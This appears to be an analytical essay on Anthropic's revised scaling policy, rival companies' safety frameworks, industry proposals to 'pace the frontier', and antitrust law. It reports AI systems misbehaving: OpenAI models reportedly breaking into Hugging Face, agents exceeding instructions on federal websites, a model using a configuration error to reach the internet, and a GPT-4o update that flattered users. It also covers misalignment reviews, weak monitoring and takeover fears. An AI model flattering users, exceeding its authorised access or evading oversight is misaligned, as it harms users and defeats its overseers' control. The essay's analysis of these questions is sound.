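In an appendix to the new policy, Anthropic makes three promises about how it will respond to its competitors. Two of them apply only to "highly capable" models, roughly those that could double the pace of AI progress.

| Situation | What Anthropic promises | Must it delay? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or is about to, and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, until it has that argument or no longer believes it has a significant lead |
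| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong argument for its safety | To reduce risk at least as much as they do | Yes, until it does |
| A competitor has a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar or lower cost | To make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The promise to delay when clearly ahead fits Fudenberg and Koh's model, in which a leading firm can slow down without falling behind. But the promise no longer applies once the company loses its clear lead, even if its AI model is no safer by then.

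The gap between the first two promises matters more, because neither obliges Anthropic to wait if it and a careless rival are close together. Askell and colleagues expected cooperation to be hardest in this kind of race, and the developers' recent models have been close. Anthropic also judges the evidence itself, and concedes it often won't know enough about its competitors to be sure which situation it is in.

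Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, leaves these three promises unchanged. Anthropic still listed it as current on 2 December. Since April, Anthropic has also said in the appendix that it remains free to pause in other circumstances and "would strongly consider" doing so. This wording makes a pause easier to explain to investors but does not require one.

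The definition of a highly capable model has changed more. Anthropic first asked whether a model could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one year. It now asks whether the overall pace of progress has doubled or will double, plausibly because of automated research. If AI tools made research much faster but other obstacles cancelled out the gain, the threshold would not be met.

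On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met this threshold, based on the models it expected to build and its overall rate of progress. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that a document published the day before said Anthropic's newest released model, Claude Mythos 5.2, did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the first is about the company's research as a whole and the second is about a single model. If Anthropic is about to build a highly capable model, its duty to delay now depends mainly on whether it has clear evidence that no competitor will soon do the same. With OpenAI and Google so close, it would be surprising if Anthropic had such evidence.

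### Was the pause ever a commitment?

Critics say that a promise to pause is worth something only if the company keeps it when pausing would hurt the company. They argue that Anthropic showed it had never really been committed to its promise by dropping it as its models approached the higher thresholds. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz accepts that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise the policy, but argues that it broke promises other people had relied on.

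The best evidence for this is what Anthropic's staff said at the time. When someone complained that the first policy did not make clear when the company would pause, Evan Hubinger, a researcher there, replied that the conditions were "very clear". Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, says employees told him more than a dozen times that the policy bound them. Such assurances made it easier for people worried about AI to work for Anthropic or support it. If the company had always meant the policy as a set of goals, it could have corrected these people.

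Few of these critics wanted Anthropic to keep the promise just because the company had made it. Habryka calls the old policy unworkable and thinks Anthropic was right to abandon it, but he also thinks a company should answer for breaking its word. Sam Bowman, another Anthropic researcher, says the company misjudged how much governments and rivals would have done by now.

Williams and Freund also disliked the change at first. They worried it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, and that other companies would use it as an excuse to weaken their own promises. They came to think an honest policy was better than a promise the company would not keep, partly because they had never expected Anthropic to pause.

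Anthropic's argument about a lone pause is plausible but incomplete. In Gan's model, one company slowing down alone still achieves about a quarter of the possible reduction in risk. A pause that hurts the company might also persuade governments that the danger is real, as Williams and Freund suggest. But Gan leaves out Anthropic's main worry, that a company that falls behind can no longer improve safety elsewhere. Nobody knows how much that influence is worth, and Anthropic has a financial interest in a high estimate.

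The argument also helps explain the new policy, but it is a weaker excuse for the old one, because competition between AI developers was obvious in 2023 and Anthropic could have made its promise conditional on what other developers did. The Seoul promise, which Anthropic also signed, is still unconditional. Anthropic could claim to be keeping it by counting only the danger its own models add to what rivals have already created, but few readers in 2024 would have understood the promise that way.

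### What replaced the pause

Anthropic now offers more information instead of a promise to pause. It publishes a report on the risks of its models every three to six months, lets outsiders review some of these reports, and keeps a public list of safety goals. The goals are not binding, but the company has met several. In October 2026 it completed an automated system for finding ways past its biological safeguards, nearly three months early, according to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026). The company sets these goals and judges its own progress, so it may have met them partly because it made them easy.

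Outside review is a better test. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that Anthropic's models were very unlikely to be hiding severe and pervasive misalignment, meaning goals or behaviour that their developer did not intend. In October METR published a review of that part of the report. METR's best guess was that Anthropic was right that the risk of catastrophe was low as of July, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause one, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and training.

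METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples withheld from the public, it also concluded that the company's monitoring was weaker than the public version suggested. Anthropic deserves some credit for showing a reviewer evidence that made it look worse. But its policy does not require it to stop when a reviewer is unconvinced. If METR is right that safety depends on the models' limited abilities, that safety will weaken as the models improve.

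Criticism became much louder when Anthropic went public. The Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, released *The MisAnthropic Statement* on 18 November, the day before an offering that raised more than $81 billion. The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself while warning of the dangers, and of using its reputation for safety to attract investors and staff. It concludes that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". Constantin (2026), in *‘Not a safe AI company’*, reports that the organisers cite Anthropic's dropped promise to pause and accuse the company of lobbying to weaken safety laws.

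*Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 people had signed the statement by 24 November. They included Nobel laureates, safety researchers and people who want AI developed as fast as possible. This range shows that distrust of Anthropic is not limited to one faction, though some signatories have run or founded other AI companies. The statement contains no new evidence about Anthropic's conduct. Its claim that the company "quietly" weakened its pledges is unfair, because Anthropic published the new policy with a long explanation.

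Twelve days later Anthropic announced that it was delaying its next major model by six weeks to develop better protections. Its chief executive said the delay could be longer if he was not satisfied with progress by January, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026). CyberScoop describes a delayed release, but ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) describes delayed training, which would also postpone any danger from using the model inside the company.

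None of the three promises about competitors clearly required this delay, and the old promise to pause had never led to a publicly known one. The policy also did not require Anthropic to withhold Mythos Preview in April, six weeks after the company dropped that promise. The written promises have therefore been a poor guide to when the company holds back. Mowshowitz said he would admit he was wrong if Anthropic paused for an extended period at an important cost. A six-week delay probably does not qualify, particularly since the company's shares rose on the news, as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*.

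### Other companies' exceptions

OpenAI made its promises conditional in April 2025, before Anthropic's rewrite. It added a clause to its safety framework allowing it to adjust its requirements if another leading developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI would first have to confirm that the danger had changed, acknowledge the adjustment publicly and judge that it did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

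As written, OpenAI's policy is stricter than Anthropic's current one, because OpenAI's safeguards stay in force until a rival has released something dangerous. Its exception is also narrower than Anthropic's 2024 exception, which applied when a rival was about to pass a threshold. But OpenAI decides for itself whether the conditions for its exception are met.

Google DeepMind's exception is broader and vaguer. Its February 2025 framework described its safeguards as recommendations for the whole industry and said that the company's own adoption of them might depend on whether other developers adopted similar ones. It did not describe how the company would decide this. Meta's 2025 framework included a comparison with other models in its definition of critical risk. A model met that definition only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophe, so a danger that a rival's model had already created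 might not count.

Each exception is reasonable for a company that expects to be more careful than its rivals, but together they could let standards fall everywhere. If one developer releases a dangerous model without safeguards, a second may relax its own safeguards in response, which gives a third more reason to do the same. The least careful developer would then set the pace, as Anthropic fears, without anyone breaking a promise.

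### How long did they test?

OpenAI spent about six months testing and improving GPT-4 before releasing it in March 2023. People have since complained repeatedly that AI companies rush their tests, but the evidence for these complaints varies.

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| OpenAI published its full safety report on GPT-4o in August 2024, nearly three months after launch | Documented |
| Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025, about three weeks before publishing a safety report | Documented |
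| OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 although some expert testers thought it felt slightly off, then withdrew it for flattering users too much | Documented by OpenAI |
| OpenAI squeezed its main safety tests of GPT-4o into about a week | Reported by staff |
| OpenAI gave some testers of its o3 model less than a week | Reported by people involved in testing |
| Sam Altman brought forward GPT-4o's launch to beat Google, cutting months of planned tests to a week | Alleged in court |

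In July 2024, The Washington Post reported employees' complaints that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o before it knew whether the model was safe to release. An OpenAI spokeswoman admitted that the launch had been stressful for staff but denied that the company had cut corners. The allegation about Altman comes from an August 2025 lawsuit by the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after long conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI denies responsibility for his death.

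OpenAI announced GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. The date fits the claim that OpenAI was racing Google, but does not prove that it shortened its tests to do so. The Financial Times reported the complaints about o3 in April 2025, and METR wrote that it had tested the model in a relatively short time. OpenAI replied that automation had made its tests faster. This is probably true, so the number of days spent testing is a crude measure of care, but automated tests find only the problems that someone thought to look for.

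Even if every allegation about GPT-4o is accurate, OpenAI may not have broken its White House promise, which was to test its models before release, without saying for how long. The late reports are easier to judge, because the companies had promised to publish reports on all significant new models. In August 2025, 60 British politicians accused Google of breaking its Seoul promises over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google said it was honouring them. It had described the first version as experimental, although the public could already use it.

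### When the law takes over

Since January 2026 a California law, SB 53, has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. They must also publish a report when they release a major new model, tell the state about serious safety incidents, and protect employees who raise concerns. New York's RAISE Act will impose similar duties when it takes effect in January 2027.

These laws turn some promises into duties but let companies choose what to promise. Under SB 53, a developer can weaken its framework as long as it publishes the change and explains why. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about what Anthropic earned every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. The law may also give companies a reason to write vaguer frameworks. In February 2026, the Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 by releasing a coding model without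 safeguards that its framework seemed to require. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous and that it had complied.

Anthropic meets its legal obligations through its Frontier Compliance Framework, which is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. California therefore may not be able to enforce the policy's promises about competitors.

European law comes closer to the original promise to pause. The AI Act requires developers of the most powerful models to assess and reduce serious risks, and since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. Companies can show that they comply by following a code of practice. Those that sign its safety chapter, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, agree to go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable. They still define acceptable risk themselves, but must now defend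 their definition to a regulator. Meta refused to sign, but the Act still applies to it.

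## Can the leading AI developers slow down together, and is it lawful?

European and Californian law both require each AI developer to manage the risks of its own models, but neither sets a speed for the industry. During 2026 the heads of the leading companies began to argue for setting one, which they called pacing. A company can slow down alone, but an agreement among several to slow down is a promise between competitors to improve their products more slowly, which antitrust law generally exists to prevent.

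### From a staff petition to one Saturday in September

In July 2026, 1,171 employees of leading AI companies signed the statement *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools for slowing down, because each company and country was under intense pressure not to slow down alone. They did not yet call for a slowdown itself. Some of the signatories were senior managers, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI. John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, added that companies should start designing such mechanisms before the government got involved.

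Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a standards body for AI. If one body set the tests for every developer, a careful company would not have to choose between keeping its own standard and matching a rival's lower one. The body would mainly decide how safe a model must be, but demanding tests would also slow every developer that had to pass them.

By September the companies were discussing a slowdown. Sam Altman told OpenAI's staff that he might try to coordinate a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). OpenAI had also stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan because it was short of computing power, so a pause in training might have hurt it less than usual.

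In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. First, AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, which could advance faster than people's ability to control it. Second, he was alarmed that OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face in July. He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable group of AI agents that behaved as badly could take over the internet through a network of hijacked computers.

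Amodei thought a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour. By 2026 there was plenty to study, and he believed that an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps:

1. Each company gives a team of outside evaluators the same kind of access as its employees.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress.
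3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify them.

His rivals answered within nine hours, according to the timings in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Elon Musk of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI), who had stayed out of earlier calls for a slowdown, wrote "Dario is right" after about an hour. Altman agreed at lunchtime that "we need to pace the frontier". That evening Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through.

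David Sacks, a former Trump official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. He said that if they didn't, the talk of a slowdown was either an election stunt or a bid to have regulations written in their favour.

### What they endorsed and what they promised

Most of the agreement that Saturday was about what the industry should do. The companies committed themselves to much less:

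| | What its leader endorsed | What it committed itself to |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | All three steps, and later a law to slow development | Embedded evaluators, and later a 14-day wait before using new models for some research |
| OpenAI | Pacing, and federal safety standards | Embedded evaluators |
| Google DeepMind | The direction of Amodei's essay | Nothing specific in Hassabis's reply |
| SpaceXAI | Amodei's essay | Nothing specific in Musk's reply |

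Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI promised that Saturday to train or release models more slowly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed with President Trump on 29 September, contained no such promise either. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes it as a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as calling on companies to press ahead, project optimism and police themselves.

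On 30 November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) called for a law that would require risk assessments, testing, audits and embedded evaluators, limit how fast AI could improve itself, and slow frontier development more generally. He still opposed stopping altogether, because he thought that authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first and that companies could build it safely. He wrote that Anthropic would stop if it ever came to believe otherwise.

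Alongside the essay, Anthropic promised that after training a model that "advances the frontier", it will wait 14 days before using it for research to make later models more capable, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. Anthropic calls the wait experimental. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*, citing Reuters. If a company trained four such models a year, a 14-day wait would keep its newest model out of this research for 56 days of the year, and a 90-day wait would do so for 360. Researchers could still use older models, so even the longer wait would slow the work without stopping it.

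Amodei also defended Anthropic's decision to stay in the race. When recruits join because of one of Anthropic's safety practices, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why they did, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. He calls this a "Race to the Top". He admits that it works better for a company in the lead, and that being in the lead also speeds up the field.

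Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replied on 2 December that Anthropic was encouraging others to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better safety. He considers the safety standards at the "top" far too low to justify this, and thinks a company could set an example from second place. Amodei concedes in a footnote that it could, though less powerfully. The case for staying level with the leaders depends largely on how much influence over other companies Anthropic would keep if it fell behind, which neither can say.

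### Did anybody slow down?

In his second essay, Amodei also says that Anthropic delayed training its next model, not just releasing it. In the passage reproduced in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he says that Anthropic put off pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks, from November to January. The main purposes, he says, were to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, and no incident prompted the decision.

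Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic led by three months, the delay would use up about half of its lead. But a reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the company had simply finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it might have done anyway. Another replied that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers from capabilities to safety, which is a greater sacrifice than an announcement. Anthropic's shares rose about 8 percent in early trading, so investors apparently did not expect the delay to cost the company much.

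OpenAI stopped training twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that the company had first stopped in July, after the attack on Hugging Face, and moved resources towards safety. OpenAI announced the second pause on Friday 25 September, hours after disclosing that its agents had gone beyond their instructions while searching federal websites (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) gives a different trigger, a research model that had used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet.

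It is unclear exactly how long this pause lasted. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026) reports that training resumed on 1 October after 11 days. That would mean the pause began around 20 September, five days before the public heard of it, but Condon dates the decision to 25 September. OpenAI did not announce that it had resumed training until 23 October, so for about three weeks outsiders had reason to think training was still paused.

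Both of OpenAI's pauses followed its own failures. The pauses are good evidence that a company will stop, at least briefly, to repair a dangerous fault, but weak evidence that it will slow down before anything has gone wrong. Anthropic's delay is a better example of pacing because the company says it acted in advance, but it is also harder to check because there was no accident or repair to leave a public record.

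Meanwhile, the companies kept releasing new models. Four days after announcing its September pause, OpenAI released a model it had rated "critical" for cyberattack ability, according to Le Recul's *OpenAI suspend l'entraînement de ses modèles* (2026). The testing firm Artificial Analysis noted that Google DeepMind released four models in seven weeks, the last on 18 November. Anthropic and OpenAI also released new versions of their best models that month.

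These releases do not prove that the September statements were empty. A company trains a model well before selling it, so a slowdown in training that began in September might not affect releases until 2027. The companies had also never agreed on what to measure. They could slow training, internal use or releases, and each would leave different evidence. Still, the autumn releases offer little evidence that the endorsements made companies wait longer before releasing finished models.

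### Evaluators with a desk in the building

Outsiders could follow a slowdown more easily if independent observers watched it from inside the companies. On 15 October Anthropic announced that it had begun giving employee-like access to a team from METR, the non-profit that had reviewed several of its risk reports. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) also names SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as evaluators, and says that evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess. Constantin's *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026) reports that Anthropic's version of the plan gives evaluators desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish what they find.

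Amodei compares embedded evaluators to the supervisors who work inside banks, but those supervisors represent a government that can punish the bank. METR can only publish its findings, and Anthropic controls some of what METR publishes.

The limits of this arrangement showed within a month. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could remove any non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, say that Anthropic had removed evidence and describe the gaps. Anthropic said it was protecting confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers".

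That is a fair reason, since an evaluator who published research secrets could speed up the race. But the same secrecy also protects Anthropic's lead, and readers can't tell why Anthropic removed any particular piece of evidence. METR was still free enough to disagree in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepted that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

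Evaluators could do more if they worked inside every leading company, because each company could then trust the others to keep to a safe pace, as Fudenberg and Koh suggest. But this would also create a legal risk, because a court can treat rivals who exchange plans through a shared outsider as if they had talked directly. Evaluators could reduce that risk by reporting to the public, or by confirming that a company had met a standard without revealing its schedule.

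### What the Sherman Act forbids

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, a US law from 1890, makes contracts and conspiracies "in restraint of trade" illegal. Almost any contract restrains somebody's trade, so courts apply the section only to unreasonable restraints. They condemn a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, without examining the effects. They judge most others by the "rule of reason", under which the plaintiff must first show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants can answer that it also helps competition, and the plaintiff can then try to show that the defendants could have achieved the same benefit in a less harmful way. Anyone who loses money through an illegal agreement can sue for three times the loss.

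An agreement to slow down would be hard to classify under this scheme. When competitors agree to produce less, courts usually rule against them without a full inquiry, and a limit on improving a product resembles a limit on producing it. A judge might still want to fully examine an unfamiliar agreement with a safety purpose. Even then, the companies could not defend it simply by arguing that racing is dangerous.

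The Supreme Court dealt with that argument in *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* in 1978. The society's code of ethics forbade engineers to compete on price. The society argued that low bids would lead to careless designs and endanger the public. The Court declined to consider whether this was true, holding that the Sherman Act "precludes inquiry into the question whether competition is good or bad". Congress can change the law if competition in some field endangers people, but the competitors can't exempt themselves.

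The ruling makes pacing harder to defend, because supporters of pacing say openly that competition makes AI more dangerous. An agreement that helps the market work would be easier to defend. For instance, a common safety test could let buyers compare models that they can't judge for themselves. The companies could then defend the test as an aid to competition, an argument that the rule of reason allows.

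A standards body can break the law too. A gas burner manufacturer complained that competitors had influenced the gas industry's certification tests and that utilities would not supply gas for its product. In 1961 the Supreme Court ruled in *Radiant Burners v. Peoples Gas* that the complaint could go ahead under section 1. An AI standards body would be open to a similar complaint if the leading developers wrote tests that only they could afford to pass.

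Antitrust law therefore treats different kinds of cooperation very differently:

| What the companies do | Likely position in the United States |
|---|---|
| One slows down on its own | Lawful |
| Several ask Congress for a law to slow everyone | Lawful, even if they would profit from it |
| They warn one another about attacks and security failures | Usually lawful if they leave out prices and product plans |
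| They adopt a common safety test | Depends on its effects and on whether it shuts out competitors |
| They agree on a maximum speed or on release dates | Risky unless a law requires or permits it |

Much of what Amodei and Altman have proposed falls in the safer rows. Antitrust law does not stop a company from letting evaluators in or delaying its own training run, and ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI does not need to wait for an exemption before addressing safety. The law is a serious obstacle mainly to a joint speed limit, but that may be the most useful agreement for companies close together in a race.

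### Two cases about cleaner cars

Regulators have twice accused carmakers of jointly holding back a technology. In January 1969 the US Justice Department sued the four largest American carmakers and the Automobile Manufacturers Association. The government said they had agreed since 1953 not to compete in developing and installing equipment to reduce smog. They had shared their patents and, according to the government, agreed on when to introduce each device.

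The companies had told California they could not fit exhaust controls before the 1967 models. In 1964 the state approved devices from outside suppliers, and the carmakers then found they could fit their own to the 1966 models. They settled the case in the autumn of 1969. They admitted nothing and paid no fine, but promised not to restrain one another's work on pollution controls.

The second case ended in July 2021, when the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million. Daimler also took part but paid nothing because it had revealed the arrangement. All three sold diesel cars that used AdBlue, a liquid that removes harmful nitrogen oxides from exhaust. From 2009 to 2014 they agreed on the size of the AdBlue tanks and on how far a car should travel between refills. They could have cleaned the exhaust better than the law required, but the agreement assured each company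 that the others would not try to. The Commission had never before punished a cartel for restricting technical development without fixing prices.

The Commission told the carmakers that some of their joint work raised no competition concerns. They had standardised the opening through which drivers fill the tank, discussed quality standards for the liquid and developed software for dosing it. AI developers could similarly distinguish building shared safety tools from promising not to do better than one another.

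In both cases the public suffered because a protective technology came late or worked less well than it could have. Supporters of pacing want to protect the public by delaying a dangerous technology, so the moral case is nearly the opposite. The legal problem is much the same, though, because competitors would still be agreeing on how fast to innovate. The smog case also shows why officials should be wary of an industry's own account of what is possible. California would not have learned that the carmakers could move faster if somebody outside the group hadn't built a working device. Outsiders have no comparable way to check how long an AI developer needs to make its next model safe.

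### Consumers sue over the slowdown

On 18 September, six days after Amodei's first essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. According to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026), the plaintiffs in *Buist v. Anthropic* accuse the companies of agreeing to improve competing products more slowly. They want triple damages and an order to stop, but they do not say that the safety concerns are fake.

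The plaintiffs say the companies proposed, accepted and confirmed the agreement in public, and their complaint contains no leaked emails. They describe Amodei's essay as the offer and his rivals' replies as the acceptance. Two days after the essay, Altman said OpenAI would not wait for an antitrust exemption. The next day Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, confirmed that the company had been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's request for legal permission as evidence that the companies knew they were coordinating.

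That last argument is weak, since careful companies also ask about the legality of conduct that turns out to be lawful. The public replies are also fairly weak evidence. Federal courts require facts that plausibly suggest an agreement, and praise for an essay from three executives does not show that they agreed on a speed, a date or a model. Joint requests for legislation are protected. Lehane's statement could matter more, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. Warnings about security failures would probably be lawful, but a discussion of training schedules could support the plaintiffs' case.

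The plaintiffs also have to show that they lost something, and the autumn's releases make this difficult. A customer who was offered four new Google models in seven weeks would struggle to prove that Google had slowed down. The companies would face greater legal risk if they did slow down together, so the lawsuit may discourage an effective agreement more than it threatens a vague one.

### Permission from the government

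Amodei asked only that the government allow competitors to hold certain conversations about safety, and did not think officials had to take part. The Trump administration dismissed the idea of an exemption as "moat-digging", business slang for building barriers that keep competitors out. In September, Trump told reporters that the United States would not be "putting on brakes".

American companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department, which may answer with a business review letter. The letter says whether the department currently intends to sue, but it does not exempt the companies from antitrust law. In 2020 the department used such letters to let medical distributors coordinate supplies of protective equipment. It also let six drug companies share information about their capacity to manufacture covid antibody treatments, on the understanding that they would not discuss prices.

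A business review letter covers only conduct that has not begun, and the department can later change its position. The letter does not bind courts, state governments or private plaintiffs, so even a favourable one would not have prevented the four consumers from suing. For full protection, the companies need Congress to act, as it did with the Defense Production Act. Under that act, the government sponsored an agreement among medical suppliers in 2020, and those who followed its terms had a defence against antitrust claims.

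European companies have even less chance of getting permission in advance. Constantin points out that the European Commission stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Companies must now judge for themselves whether an agreement's benefits meet the legal conditions, and defend that judgment if challenged. The Commission has written a limited safe harbour for competitors who set sustainability standards together, but none for AI safety.

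A law that slowed every developer directly would avoid most of these problems, because the companies would be obeying the government rather than one another. This is the strongest reason for the change of emphasis in Amodei's second essay. A law could also cover companies that would never join a voluntary agreement. But companies would help shape the law, and large ones can afford more lobbyists.

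### Who gains from a slower race?

Critics have good reason to consider the interests of a company that proposes a slowdown. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Anthropic was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares when it asked everyone to slow down. If every company trained new models less often, each would spend less on computing and could sell its existing models for longer. Customers would wait longer for better models and might pay more in the meantime.

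A safety agreement and a cartel can have the same effect on companies' profits, so profits don't show which one an agreement is. The two firms with a driver-assistance system both earned more when both tested than when both rushed. An agreement to test would therefore have raised their profits by the same amount whether they made it to protect pedestrians or to avoid competing. Safety agreements and cartels differ in their effects on other people, but under Professional Engineers a court can't accept fewer injuries as a sufficient reason for competing less.

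How much a slowdown protects the leading companies depends on its form. If only the most advanced companies slow down, others can catch up. Expensive tests that apply to everyone are more likely to shut out small competitors. A limit on the whole industry's speed could preserve the current ranking. To judge whether a particular proposal is self-interested, it therefore helps to look at who bears the burden. The 14-day wait and the six-week delay, for example, burden only Anthropic.

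The companies' argument also has merit. If they can't legally discuss their pace with each other and slowing down alone means losing, each company has to keep racing even if all of them would prefer to stop. Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher who signed the July statement, wrote that no actor was willing to stop unilaterally. Antitrust law was not designed for a product whose makers think it might cause a catastrophe, and it gives them no way to act on that belief together.

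But the law explains only part of their behaviour. OpenAI or Google could lawfully announce a six-week delay of its own, and Anthropic has shown that a company can do this without upsetting its shareholders. Delays could build on one another if each company saw what the others had done and decided independently to match it. Such a sequence would be fragile, and lawful only if nobody had arranged it beforehand.

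### Developers outside the agreement

Even a perfect agreement among the four companies would leave others free to continue. Meta's chief AI scientist signed the July statement, but Meta was not among the companies whose leaders endorsed a slower pace on 12 September. China is the larger difficulty. Berkowitz found nobody there who had changed their mind in a similar way, and Amodei himself wrote that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead.

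Amodei estimates that American developers are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. Suppose the lead is nine months, and the Americans halve their speed while the Chinese continue at full speed. The lead shrinks by half a month every month and disappears after 18 months. The Americans make nine months' worth of progress in that time, which gives them nine extra months for safety work. If they stopped completely, the lead would disappear in nine months, and they would still gain nine months. The size of the slowdown changes how soon the Chinese catch up, but the total delay before then can't exceed the original lead.

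This calculation assumes that Chinese progress does not depend on American progress. Chinese developers have learned partly from the outputs of American models, a technique called distillation, so they would have less to learn if American models improved more slowly. A domestic slowdown could then last longer than the lead alone would allow. Amodei also wants stricter controls on the sale of advanced chips to China, which would extend the lead if they worked.

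In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) thinks this is still far too little. He believes that making superintelligent AI safe with high confidence would take many years of slower progress, so the United States needs an agreement with China. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate. If China seemed determined to race anyway, he would resume as slowly as possible without losing. He disagrees with Amodei mostly about how long the safety work will take. Without China, American companies could gain much of the time needed if the work takes a year or two, but only a small part of it if the work takes ten.

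Amodei does not expect China to accept a speed limit soon. As ABC News describes his plan, the easiest agreement would ban a few obviously dangerous uses, such as making biological weapons. It would be harder to agree on testing models before release, perhaps through a global standards body, and harder still to limit how fast AI can improve itself. He compares a speed limit to the Cold War treaties that capped the number of nuclear missiles while leaving each side enough to deter the other.

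In September Trump and President Xi Jinping made a modest start by agreeing to share information about the dangers of AI, and their governments are setting up a hotline for reporting incidents. A hotline could help them contain an accident, but it would not let either side see how fast the other was training new models. Missile treaties worked partly because governments could count silos by satellite, but nobody can count training runs that way. The evaluators inside Anthropic can publish only what the company allows.
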